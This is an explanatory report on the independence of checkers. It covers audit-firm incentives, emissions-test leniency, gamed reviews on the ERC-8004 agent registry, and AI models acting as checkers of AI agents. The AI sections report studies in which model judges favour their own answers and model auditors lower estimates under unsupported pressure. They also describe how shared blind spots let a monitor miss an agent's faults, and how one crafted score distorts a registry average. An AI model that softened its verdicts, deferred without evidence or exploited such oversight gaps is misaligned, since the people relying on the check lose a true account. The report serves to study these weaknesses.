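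A 1995 US law reduced how much auditors can lose in investor lawsuits. Investors could previously recover their whole loss from any one party at fault, but now each party generally pays only for its own share. If investors lose $500 million, the company is bankrupt, and the auditor is 10 percent to blame, the auditor now owes $50 million, whereas before it could have owed the full $500 million. Moore and colleagues argue that such distant and uncertain penalties influence an auditor less than the immediate loss of a client.

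The effects of lawsuits and reputation are hard to separate in the United States, because the largest audit firms have both the most valuable reputations and the most money for investors to claim. The Japanese evidence suggests that reputation has some effect by itself. It does not show that reputation could replace liability, since the fraud at Kanebo happened when auditors in Japan had little to fear from the courts.

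### Whether consulting fees buy leniency

Auditors once earned much of their money from other work for the companies they audited. By 1999, non-audit services made up 66 percent of the major accounting firms' revenues and 70 percent of their profits. If this income made auditors lenient, companies that paid more for non-audit services should have received fewer unfavourable opinions.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. They found no significant link between the likelihood of a warning and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They take this as a sign that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the gain from pleasing a client.

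Another study, *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, also found no link between consulting fees and warnings. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning. One would expect the opposite if audit fees bought leniency, though a company in trouble probably also takes more work to audit.

These findings count against the simplest claim, that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them most, but they are weaker evidence about subtler favours. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern warnings and similar measures are too crude to detect the effect. A missing warning is also unusually easy to notice, because the company may go bankrupt within months. Reputation should work best in this situation, so auditors could be strict about going-concern warnings and still give way on how to value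 an asset.

### Bias that the checker does not notice

The reputation argument assumes that a checker knows when it is taking a risk. Moore and colleagues think most auditors don't, because people tend to accept evidence for a conclusion that suits them and look for faults in evidence against it. An auditor might let a borderline practice pass one year and accept something slightly worse the next, because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake. After a few years, the auditor may be helping to conceal a fraud that it would have rejected at the start.

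An experiment with 139 auditors from a large US firm gives this some support. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave the auditors five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second 21 percent.

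Nobody's fee was at stake, and the auditors had recently moved from Andersen after it closed, so they had good reason to be careful. But there was no neutral group for comparison, so part of the gap could come from auditors being too harsh when they worked for the investor. The valuations the two groups put forward also differed in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

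A second experiment tested whether people believed their own biased judgments. Its 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, played the buyer or seller of a company or an agent advising one of them. Each agent gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenter would see, and earned a $3 bonus if the private one was close to a valuation by a panel of experts. The private valuations were biased too. If hired checkers also believe their own biased judgments, the threat of losing their reputation will affect them less, because they do not think they are doing anything that could damage it. The threat could still lead their firm to hire someone less involved to review their work.

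### Audit committees and rotation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, moved the job of hiring a listed company's auditor from management to an audit committee of independent directors. Managers can no longer dismiss an auditor on their own, so an auditor should be less likely to lose a client by being strict.

However, the company still pays the auditor, and the committee may depend on managers for much of what it knows about the audit. Lennox's evidence from before the Act suggests that committees could object to opinion shopping but not stop it. An auditor's dependence on a client's fees seems to have distorted accounts less after 2002. But the Act also created a regulator to inspect audit firms, restricted consulting work and increased penalties for fraud, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the committees.

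In the 2006 article, Moore and colleagues consider the Act's independence rules more appearance than substance. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, but the firm can stay. Auditors can still take jobs with the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with managers. Moore and colleagues would prefer companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule, so that a firm with no past decisions to defend examines the accounts.

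In DeAngelo's framework, compulsory rotation weakens both an auditor's incentive to approve false accounts and its incentive to refuse. Suppose rotation halves the future profits from every client. In the earlier example, the client that wants false accounts approved is then worth $500,000 instead of $1 million, but the large auditor's expected loss from exposure also halves, to about $2.5 million, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Rotation helps more towards the end of a term, when the client has few fees left to offer and the other clients' business is still at risk. It may also make discovery more likely, since the next auditor has little reason to hide its predecessor's mistakes.

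It is unclear whether forcing companies to change auditors improves audits. Several older studies found that audits got worse the longer an auditor kept the same client, but those companies had chosen how long to keep their auditors, so the studies are a poor guide to what happens when the law forces a change. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) gives reasons why a new firm may not bring a new view. Large firms use similar methods, and a new auditor struggling with an unfamiliar client may concentrate on the same areas as its predecessor.

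### When customers want a lenient checker

Reputation can also make a checker less honest. Many places require cars to pass an emissions test and let private garages do the testing. Drivers want their cars to pass, and it's mostly other people who breathe the exhaust. A garage with a reputation for strict testing may therefore lose customers.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. They stood to gain the driver's repair business, which was worth over $2,200 a year for one model of Jeep. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

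Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. That is a small effect, but since only 7 percent of cars failed, it means that about one car in 100 that would have failed now passed. Three comparisons suggest that the reason was competition for customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
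- The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001. The rules for these cars made it easier for a mechanic to erase stored fault codes and still get a pass.
- Stations in their first year responded several times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

The last result fits DeAngelo's argument, because a new station has few regular customers to lose, and 40 percent of new stations closed within a year anyway.

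Nobody can trace a smoggy day to one false certificate, so detecting cheating depends on the state. New York carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of stations in 2010, some undercover. These inspections and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Cheating still seems to have been common. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed at once.

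The effect of competition was much larger in Chile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a new competitor entered a market, existing stations' pass rates for the combined emissions and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90 percent, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars as before. Measured air pollution rose by about 20 percent.

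Barahona and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how much competition already existed. A single firm served about half of the Chilean markets, and the largest jump came when a second firm arrived. In New York, many stations already had rivals and may already have been lenient, so one more made little difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several stations compete, they also found almost no effect, despite other signs of cheating there. Stations can therefore be very lenient even where extra competition has little effect.

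Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new rival opened. Concern for reputation seems to have made existing stations more lenient, because they wanted to become known for easy passes while they still had the market to themselves.

A company being audited wants investors to believe its accounts, so it has some reason to pay for an auditor they trust, whereas a driver gets the same certificate from a strict station as from a lenient one. The purchasing agent's position is closer to the driver's if its payment service accepts a pass from any verifier. A good reputation will help a verifier win business only if the payment service, or the firm behind the agent, treats its verdicts differently from those of a verifier with a bad reputation.

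### A new name for less than a cent

The owner of a discredited software verifier can register a new identity and offer the same program under it. This is much easier than rebuilding a disgraced audit firm, which has to find new premises, staff and clients. The ease of starting again would matter less if clients were slow to trust new identities. The best evidence on whether they are comes from ERC-8004, the registry standard for agents, which includes a public record of clients' reviews.

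Xiong and colleagues studied 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Most were not working agents, since only 3, 4 and 15 percent respectively had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The reviews were also unreliable, because anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can post one without showing that they used the agent, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening another wallet. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of reviews on each chain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

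A reader who takes a simple average of the reviews can be misled by a single entry, since the registry sets no practical limit on the score. To move an average from *m* to a target *T* when there are already *n* reviews, a manipulator posts one review with the score:

(*n* + 1) × *T* − *n* × *m*

If ten honest reviews average 40, one review of 590 raises the average to 90. One review can also lower an average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

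Capping scores at 100 helps only a little. If ten reviews average 80, it takes ten more perfect scores to reach 90. But most agents had so few reviews that the median number of perfect scores needed was one on every chain.

| Chain | Registrations | Median cost of one review | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no reviews left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 5.5 cents | 73.5% | 15.8% |
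| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 0.42 cents | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 0.27 cents | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if the money that first went into their wallets could be traced to a common source. A common source does not prove coordination, because unrelated people can receive their first coins from the same exchange or platform. However, the largest groups also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Flagged reviewers had written 41 percent of the reviews on Ethereum, compared with over 90 percent on the other two chains.

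The ERC-8004 specification warns about fake reviewers and relies on other services to filter them out, so nobody was meant to rely on a raw average. Filtering could make the records more useful, but it can't recover honest reviews that nobody wrote. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents had only reviews that a filter would remove.

The study covers clients' reviews of agents. It can't show whether validators give honest verdicts, because their registry had not been deployed. It does show that if payment services chose verifiers by similar reviews, a verifier caught giving false passes could return under a new name with a good score for a few cents. Its owner could also buy an established identity, because identities are transferable tokens. Lawsuits would be little help if the owner were anonymous or had no assets.

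Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each review to a real payment or task and making a score more expensive to influence as more money depends on it. Payment records alone would not stop an owner from paying their own verifier from a second wallet, because the owner would get the money back, minus the network's fees. Xiong and colleagues also suggest a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute, and this would be harder to avoid.

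The same idea could apply to verifiers. Suppose a verifier has to deposit $5,000 and loses it if someone proves it gave a false pass. With the chances of discovery and tracing from the first example, a false pass would cost it $1,250 on average, even if it could change its name the next day. Someone would still have to find the false pass, trace it to the verifier and decide the dispute.

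## When the checker is itself an AI model

A deposit gives a verifier's owner a reason to avoid false passes, but it can't help the verifier catch a fault it is unable to detect. This limit matters most when the checker is an AI model, because the supervised agent may run on the same model. Suppose a bogus supplier sends the purchasing agent a forged safety certificate, and the agent's model takes it for genuine. A verifier running on the same model will probably make the same mistake, even if the firm picked it, paid it in advance and promised it no further business. Rules about who hires and pays a checker can remove its reasons for leniency, but not the errors it shares with the agent.

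### Three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that every audit of an AI agent, or by one, should report three grades of independence:

- *Principal independence* depends on who controls the checker. ("Principal" here means the party behind the checker, not the party for whom the supervised agent acts.)
- *Substrate independence* depends on which components the checker and the supervised agent share, such as the model, the data that shaped its behaviour, the tools, the guardrails and the servers.
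- *Evidence independence* depends on where the evidence comes from and who could have altered it unnoticed.

| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the two share | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supervised agent or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the agent can't edit but its operator or provider can |
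| 2 | An outside organization that the supervised party pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed records with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component; the checker also uses fixed rules and its own route to the data | Records from protected hardware, which also reveal fabrication at the source |

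The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point can spoil a check. The $2 verifier in the purchasing example might get a 2 for control, since it is a separate company and is paid from the agent's wallet. If it ran on the agent's model and read only the agent's summary of the order, its overall grade would be 0. A regulator's own auditor that worked the same way would also get a 0.

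If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. The grades also don't account for missing evidence. An agent that sends three genuine invoices and withholds a fourth can earn a 3 for evidence, because nobody altered the invoices it sent. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

So far the only test of the scheme is a calculation from assumed values. In one case, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the supervised agent's model family to review logs that the provider controls. The calculation assumes that 90 percent of the second agent's misses share a cause with the supervised agent's misses, and that the team reports 60 percent of what the second agent finds. Under these assumptions, the audit reveals 5.9 percent of the missed faults that left a trace in the logs. Other plausible assumptions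 give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

An outside firm using the same model family would do little better, at 8.9 percent for most kinds of fault. An internal team with a different model and tamper-evident records would find and report at least 51.6 percent. These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured. Nobody has planted faults in working agents to see whether audits with higher grades catch more of them.

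### The chance that both miss a fault

Let *a* be the share of faults that the agent misses and *b* the share that the checker misses. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability *a* × *b*. To allow for correlation, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The variance is then *a*(1 − *a*) for the agent and *b*(1 − *b*) for the checker. The correlation, *r*, is the amount by which joint misses exceed *a* × *b*, divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging gives:

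chance that both miss = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If each misses 10 percent of faults, *a* × *b* is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. The share of faults that both miss is therefore 1 percent if they are independent and 5.5 percent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it is 10 percent, and the checker catches no additional faults.

Suppose 1,000 drafts each contain one fault. The agent repairs 900 and sends the checker the 100 drafts that are still faulty. An independent checker lets 10 of them through, while a checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's lets 55 through. Either checker would miss 100 faults if it reviewed all 1,000 original drafts, but 55 of the correlated checker's misses would be faults that the agent also missed.

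Correlations of this size are realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges with that correlation and error rates of 8 percent, the formula gives a 4.8 percent chance that both are wrong on a question, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent.

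Buying a judge from another company did not help much. In a larger group of leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each question, since hard questions that every judge gets wrong could produce such figures. The correlation hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only slightly on another.

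Small models that anyone can download were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Suppose a leading model does the work and is wrong 11 percent of the time, the average for its group. If wrong judgments behave like missed faults, checking by a second leading model would leave 5.3 percent of the work wrong and unnoticed, and checking by a small model would leave 4.8 percent. The small model would also object to about 33 percent of the correct work, compared with 6 percent for the leading model. A weak checker can therefore catch a strong agent's mistakes as well as a strong checker can, but someone has to deal with the additional false alarms.

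Adding more checkers helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *n* correlated votes into the equivalent number of independent ones:

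*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, and its best single member on 71.8 percent.

The correlation between pairs of checkers isn't enough to determine how often a whole panel will miss the same fault. Suppose each of nine checkers misses 10 percent of faults and the correlation between any two is about 0.44. If most joint misses come from a blind spot they all share, all nine will miss 4.6 percent of faults. If faults instead range from easy to hard, the figure could be 0.9 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculation, and accept that only tests with three or more checkers can tell the two cases apart.

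Using more capable models may not stop the agent and checker from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same developer or were both highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reported that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. But more capable models make fewer mistakes, so the number that both the agent and the checker miss can still fall.

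Human experts share training and habits too, but probably to a lesser degree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### Drifting towards a like-minded checker

An agent that picks checkers by their record may come to favour one that shares its blind spots. In the example with 1,000 drafts, suppose the independent and correlated checkers also each wrongly fail 5 percent of the 900 repaired drafts. The independent checker then passes 865 drafts and the correlated one passes 910.

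The agent has repaired every fault it could see, so it has reason to think all 1,000 drafts are sound. If it judges the checkers on that basis, the correlated one appears to be right 91 percent of the time and the independent one 86.5 percent. If the agent always uses the checker that agrees with it more often, 55 faulty drafts get through, compared with 10 under the independent checker. If it instead stays with a checker after a pass and switches after a fail, the correlated checker gets 60 percent of the calls, and about 37 faulty drafts get through.

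This can happen even if nobody wants a lenient verdict and neither checker softens its verdicts to please a customer. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it, because both checkers miss 10 percent of faults and wrongly fail 5 percent of sound work. The firm would have to test the checkers on faults that its own agent had missed.

Experiments support the main premise. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 21 models judge answers to logic, mathematics and general knowledge problems. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own model family more often, but accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

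Lu and colleagues also estimated how much a model would improve if it kept producing answers until a verifier accepted one. This gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that the model gets right without a verifier. It was smallest when a model verified its own answers and largest when the verifier came from another model family. The researchers chose the pairings, so they did not observe whether an agent would gradually come to favour a checker that tends to agree with it.

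### Whether model judges favour their own family

A model judge might also prefer text that resembles its own writing. Counting how often judges prefer their own answers isn't enough to establish this, because a strong model's answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them.

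Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the models reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so concealing names is not much of a safeguard. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which judges were right about a given answer, but the eight answers to a question can't all deserve a higher place.

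Ansari and colleagues found a similar gap for model families, but their average includes each model's judgments of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, excluded those judgments. In the four older model families it tested, judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61 percent after adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge.

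Other studies disagree about how common this bias is:

- Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers of roughly equal quality. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed almost no bias.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no clear preference for a judge's own family.
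- Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-examined an experiment with five models from 2024 or earlier. They did not detectably favour their own writing, but all of them preferred text by models to text by people. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, whereas people chose them 36 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

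Some current models clearly favour their own answers, but a buyer can't assume that a particular checker does. For a checker that passes or fails work, this bias is probably a smaller problem than shared errors, because a preference for familiar prose should matter mainly in close cases. If models generally prefer model-written text, choosing a different vendor won't remove the bias.

### Pressure from colleagues and clients

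An AI checker may also change its verdict when somebody objects. Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* by having models play a senior associate at an audit firm. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and reasoning level. The models estimated three items in a fictional manufacturer's accounts, such as how much to set aside for unpaid customer bills. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

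After each estimate, the model received a message saying that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low and wanted it reconsidered. The objector was the partner in charge, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). None of them offered an argument or new evidence. Under auditing standards, a client's unsupported objection should carry no weight.

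Wang measured changes as a percentage of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. The company's figure was always lower, so "too high" pushed the model towards what the client wanted. The table shows the average response to "too high" in six of the 12 settings.

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
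| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | −14 | −20 | −12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 | −18 | −57 | +3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | −41 | −30 | −49 | −6 |

In the unpaid bills case, a change of −20 would lower the estimate by about $220,000. The Qwen figures are less reliable, because that model often changed its estimate even when nobody objected. When the objector thought the estimate was too low, most models raised it. The partner's objection raised Sonnet's estimates by 30 percent of the gap on average, and the GPT-6 models' by 8 to 23 percent.

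GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered an estimate when the CFO called it too high. Models generally yielded more to people with no stake in the result, including the reviewer from another firm. Some messages hinted at a reward, either a promotion from the partner or a job with the client. The models changed their estimates less and referred the matter to a superior more often after these hints than after an irrelevant remark of similar length. But the hints also praised the model's work, and praise alone may explain part of the models' firmness.

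Human auditors seem to behave differently. In the studies that Wang reviews, they gave in to superiors who wanted them to approve questionable accounts and, within limits, to clients, while pressure from peers had little effect in the classic experiment. The comparison is loose because the AI experiment included no human auditors.

The experiment didn't test fee pressure, since the models were never told that the firm might lose the client. In a real audit, a client could press the partner, whose career may depend on the account, and the partner could then press the model. Opus and most of the GPT-6 settings would mostly resist, but Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen would often give in. A purchasing agent that disputes a failed check might have a similar effect if the checker takes it for a colleague rather than a client. Wang warns that two agents reviewing each other could agree out of deference,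 and that the record would show only the agreement.

### What a model checker offers

An AI checker has no salary to protect and no prospect of a job with the client. If it starts each audit afresh, it also has no past approvals to defend. These are advantages over a human auditor who depends on one client.

Bias is also much easier to detect in a model than in a human auditor. A tester can give a model the same case a thousand times and change only the name of the client or the payer, whereas an auditor can't judge the same case twice with a fresh mind, which is why Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had to compare two separate groups. Testing is cheap, too. Scoring the answers in Yang and colleagues' study cost $77.81, and they estimate that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

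Repeat runs do not always give the same results, however. When Wang repeated part of the experiment, the share of cases in which Claude Haiku changed its estimate rose by eight percentage points. In the data that Żatuchin re-examined, GPT-3.5 chose whichever text came first 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another on the same day. A tester therefore needs to run the test many times on a fixed version of the model.

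Cheap tests can also miss the same mistakes as the checker. Yang and colleagues saved money by having two other models score the answers. They compared the models' scores on a sample of difficult cases with human judgments and found about 80 percent agreement. Without such a comparison, a test in which models supply the right answers could miss any mistake they share with the checker.

### The vendor's interests

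Even if the fee doesn't influence the model, the company that sells its verdicts wants the income. Like the owner of the strict verifier in the earlier example, the company can make the checker more lenient to keep customers, for instance by rewriting the model's instructions.

A vendor that loosens a setting in its AI checker can affect every verdict it sells, whereas a human audit partner who gives in to a client usually affects only that client's accounts. The vendor's change should be easier to detect, because a customer can rerun a set of old cases after each update. The vendor could still give large customers a more lenient version, or testers a stricter one, so the test cases should look like ordinary paid requests and come from different accounts.

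A checker's vendor may also sell the model that the supervised agent runs on. Each fail then counts against the vendor's own product, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But the vendor may earn more when a fail makes the agent redo the work. Which interest is stronger will depend on the contract, and a record of who paid for the check would not show either one.

Using a specialist vendor removes that conflict but may not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to judge work against set criteria. General-purpose models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and a specialist model from a second vendor shared many of the general-purpose models' mistakes. A firm that pays a specialist for a second opinion may therefore get largely the same judgment.

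## How AI developers' outside checkers are chosen and paid

AI developers are also supervised agents when outsiders check their models or safety practices. Customers, investors and governments rely on these checks, and a dangerous model could also harm people who have no dealings with the company. Developers have so far chosen their own outside checkers. Several US proposals would let them keep choosing, but only from private bodies that a government has approved. These bodies are *licensed verifiers*, which the bills call independent verification organizations (IVOs).

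### The case for licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version of the idea *regulatory markets*. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and developers must pay for oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the argument for this approach before criticizing it. The argument is that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and any detailed rules they write will soon be out of date. Private verifiers, on this view, are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods.

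Suppose a government decides that no released model may give a novice useful help making a pathogen. One verifier might have biologists question each model before release, while another might attack the filters that block dangerous answers. The government doesn't need to know which method is better as long as it can tell whether the models are safe.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, calls his version *private governance* and compares it to bank supervision. Developers would choose whether to join. Those that met a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. The government could authorize any number of private bodies, which would compete on factors such as cost and how they verify compliance.

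The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents separation of roles as the main benefit, since the company that builds a system would no longer also test it and set the standard. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers by pointing out that drug companies do not approve their own drugs and listed companies do not approve their own accounts. However, a drug company can't choose its regulator, whereas a developer could choose among licensed verifiers, just as a listed company can choose its auditor.

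### What the threat of losing a licence can do

A licence gives a verifier more to lose than its reputation. Suppose a verifier has six clients, each worth $5 million in future profits, and one will leave unless it gets a false pass. Refusing costs the verifier $5 million. If it agrees and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all six clients, worth $30 million. Refusing is therefore the better choice if the chance of losing the licence is above about 17 percent. If there were no licence to lose and exposure drove away only half of the other five clients, the chance of exposure would have to be above 40 percent.

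The Japanese audit evidence supports the same conclusion, since ChuoAoyama's clients left in large numbers only after the regulator suspended it. However, the threat of suspension deters false passes only if the government catches them often enough. New York's emissions stations could lose their state licences, but cheating still seems to have been common.

This is a problem for the theory, because the case for private verifiers starts from the government's lack of expertise. If an agency can't judge an AI model, it may not be able to judge whether a verifier was right to pass one. Supporters can reply that results are easier to judge than methods, which is convincing for frequent harms, such as leaks of personal data, but much less so for rare disasters. If a lenient verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the verifier has about a 90 percent chance of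 a clean record after ten years. A strict verifier whose clients have a 0.1 percent chance each year has about a 99 percent chance of a clean record, so the government would learn little from comparing the two.

Testing models directly would give earlier warning, but *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that it remains very difficult to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. CDT still thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but the difficulty of designing evaluations leaves verifiers a lot of room to cater to a client.

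A government may also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence if that verifier has certified most of the large developers, because they would all lose their certificates at once. This is more likely when few verifiers are licensed, but licensing many gives developers more chances to find a lenient one.

Suppose that under Ball's voluntary version, certification would save a developer $20 million a year in expected legal costs, but satisfying the strictest verifier would cost $25 million. The developer will pick a less demanding verifier or stay out. Under Hadfield's compulsory version, it can't stay out, but it can still look for the least demanding verifier on the list.

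### Who picks, who pays and who can dismiss

Lawmakers have taken up the idea in several forms. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from liability. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification helps a developer in court but does not fully protect it from liability. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

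Two arrangements rest on the companies' own promises. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The second is a set of pilots that OpenAI calls embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside the company.

| Arrangement | Status | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
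|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The developer, among licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, or the licensing authority |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in the 2026 session | The developer, among bodies the attorney general accredits | The developer | The developer, or the attorney general |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The developer, among up to five approved verifiers | The developer | The developer, or the consumer-protection department |
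| White House accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | The developer | Left to the developer and the checker | The developer |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Announced on November 16, 2026 | OpenAI | Varies; Transluce takes no fee but receives free computing | OpenAI |

The last column is partly an inference. A client can normally decline to renew a contract, and an authority that grants a licence can normally withdraw it. A bill could limit the client's power by requiring a developer to explain to the regulator why it changed verifiers, much as listed companies must report a change of auditor.

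The federal bill and the two state schemes also differ in how they handle unfavourable audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would report to federal overseers, so a developer could not simply hide one. If a scheme is voluntary and has no such rule, a developer that fails with one verifier can go to another, as the purchasing agent could.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to *The Inspector*, published by thesythesis.ai, the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire verifiers for two audits a year. It would also have protected whistleblowers from retaliation. That protection could matter as much as the choice of verifier, since an employee may be the only person who knows what the developer left out of the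 files it gave the auditors.

Supporters do not entirely agree on what a verifier should check. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, a Fathom author wrote that verification should test the product, as a crash test does, and not just check whether the company kept its word. An audit of risk management is closer to the latter, so a developer could pass it by carefully following a poor plan.

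The accord is even less specific. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and an independent board committee to oversee their findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up what it asks of companies as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements for assessors, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions. Binding rules may eventually supply them. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*,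 in Open Magazine, reports that the White House was considering such rules based on the accord.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The *AI Frontiers* essay argues that licensed verification is fundamentally flawed because developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, giving them a financial reason to relax their standards. The evidence from credit ratings and vehicle inspections makes this a serious objection. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses a developer's risks has its own money at stake.

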